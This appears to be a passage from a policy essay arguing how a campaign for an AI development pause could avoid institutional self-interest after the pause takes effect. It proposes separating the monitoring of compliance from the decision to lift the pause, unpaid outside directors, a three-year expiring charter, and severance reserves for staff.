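The campaign should not apply that test itself. Once a pause takes effect, the staff who defend it will have salaries, reputations and friendships that depend on AI remaining dangerous. They would face the temptation that Sills saw in union leaders, and unlike the polio foundation, they would not need a new goal. Because nobody can prove that an AI system will never do harm, they could always find another reason why the evidence was not good enough.

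Keeping a pause in place too long can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause the day after the midterm elections, a user who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Nobody knows how many treatments a pause would delay, but a campaign that kept one going for five years after researchers had solved the safety problems would share the blame for any delays. People who supported the pause in good faith would have reason to feel cheated.

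The companies have the opposite bias and much more money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that suit it. Karpf makes a related complaint from the other side, that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. If the campaign closes completely to avoid its own bias, it will leave the companies' bias unopposed, and the best-informed people still involved when regulators consider lifting a pause will be those who profit from lifting it.

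After a treaty or a strong statute takes effect, the campaign can keep the people who monitor compliance and close most of its other operations. It no longer needs marches, advertising or recruitment, which take up many of its people. The remaining organization could report breaches and publish evidence without having a vote on when the pause ends. Landmine Monitor is a reasonable model for the reporting but not for this restriction, since its editors never have to ask whether the ban on mines has served its purpose.

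The caretaker body's directors and staff would also need a reason to accept its closure. Its founders could appoint unpaid directors from outside the campaign, like the ones who voted to close Freedom to Marry, and write a charter that expires every three years unless the directors renew it. The charter could also require the body to close six months after the panel finds that the test has been met. The reserve fund could hold enough severance to cover the staff, since people who know they will be paid to leave are more likely to admit that the body should close.
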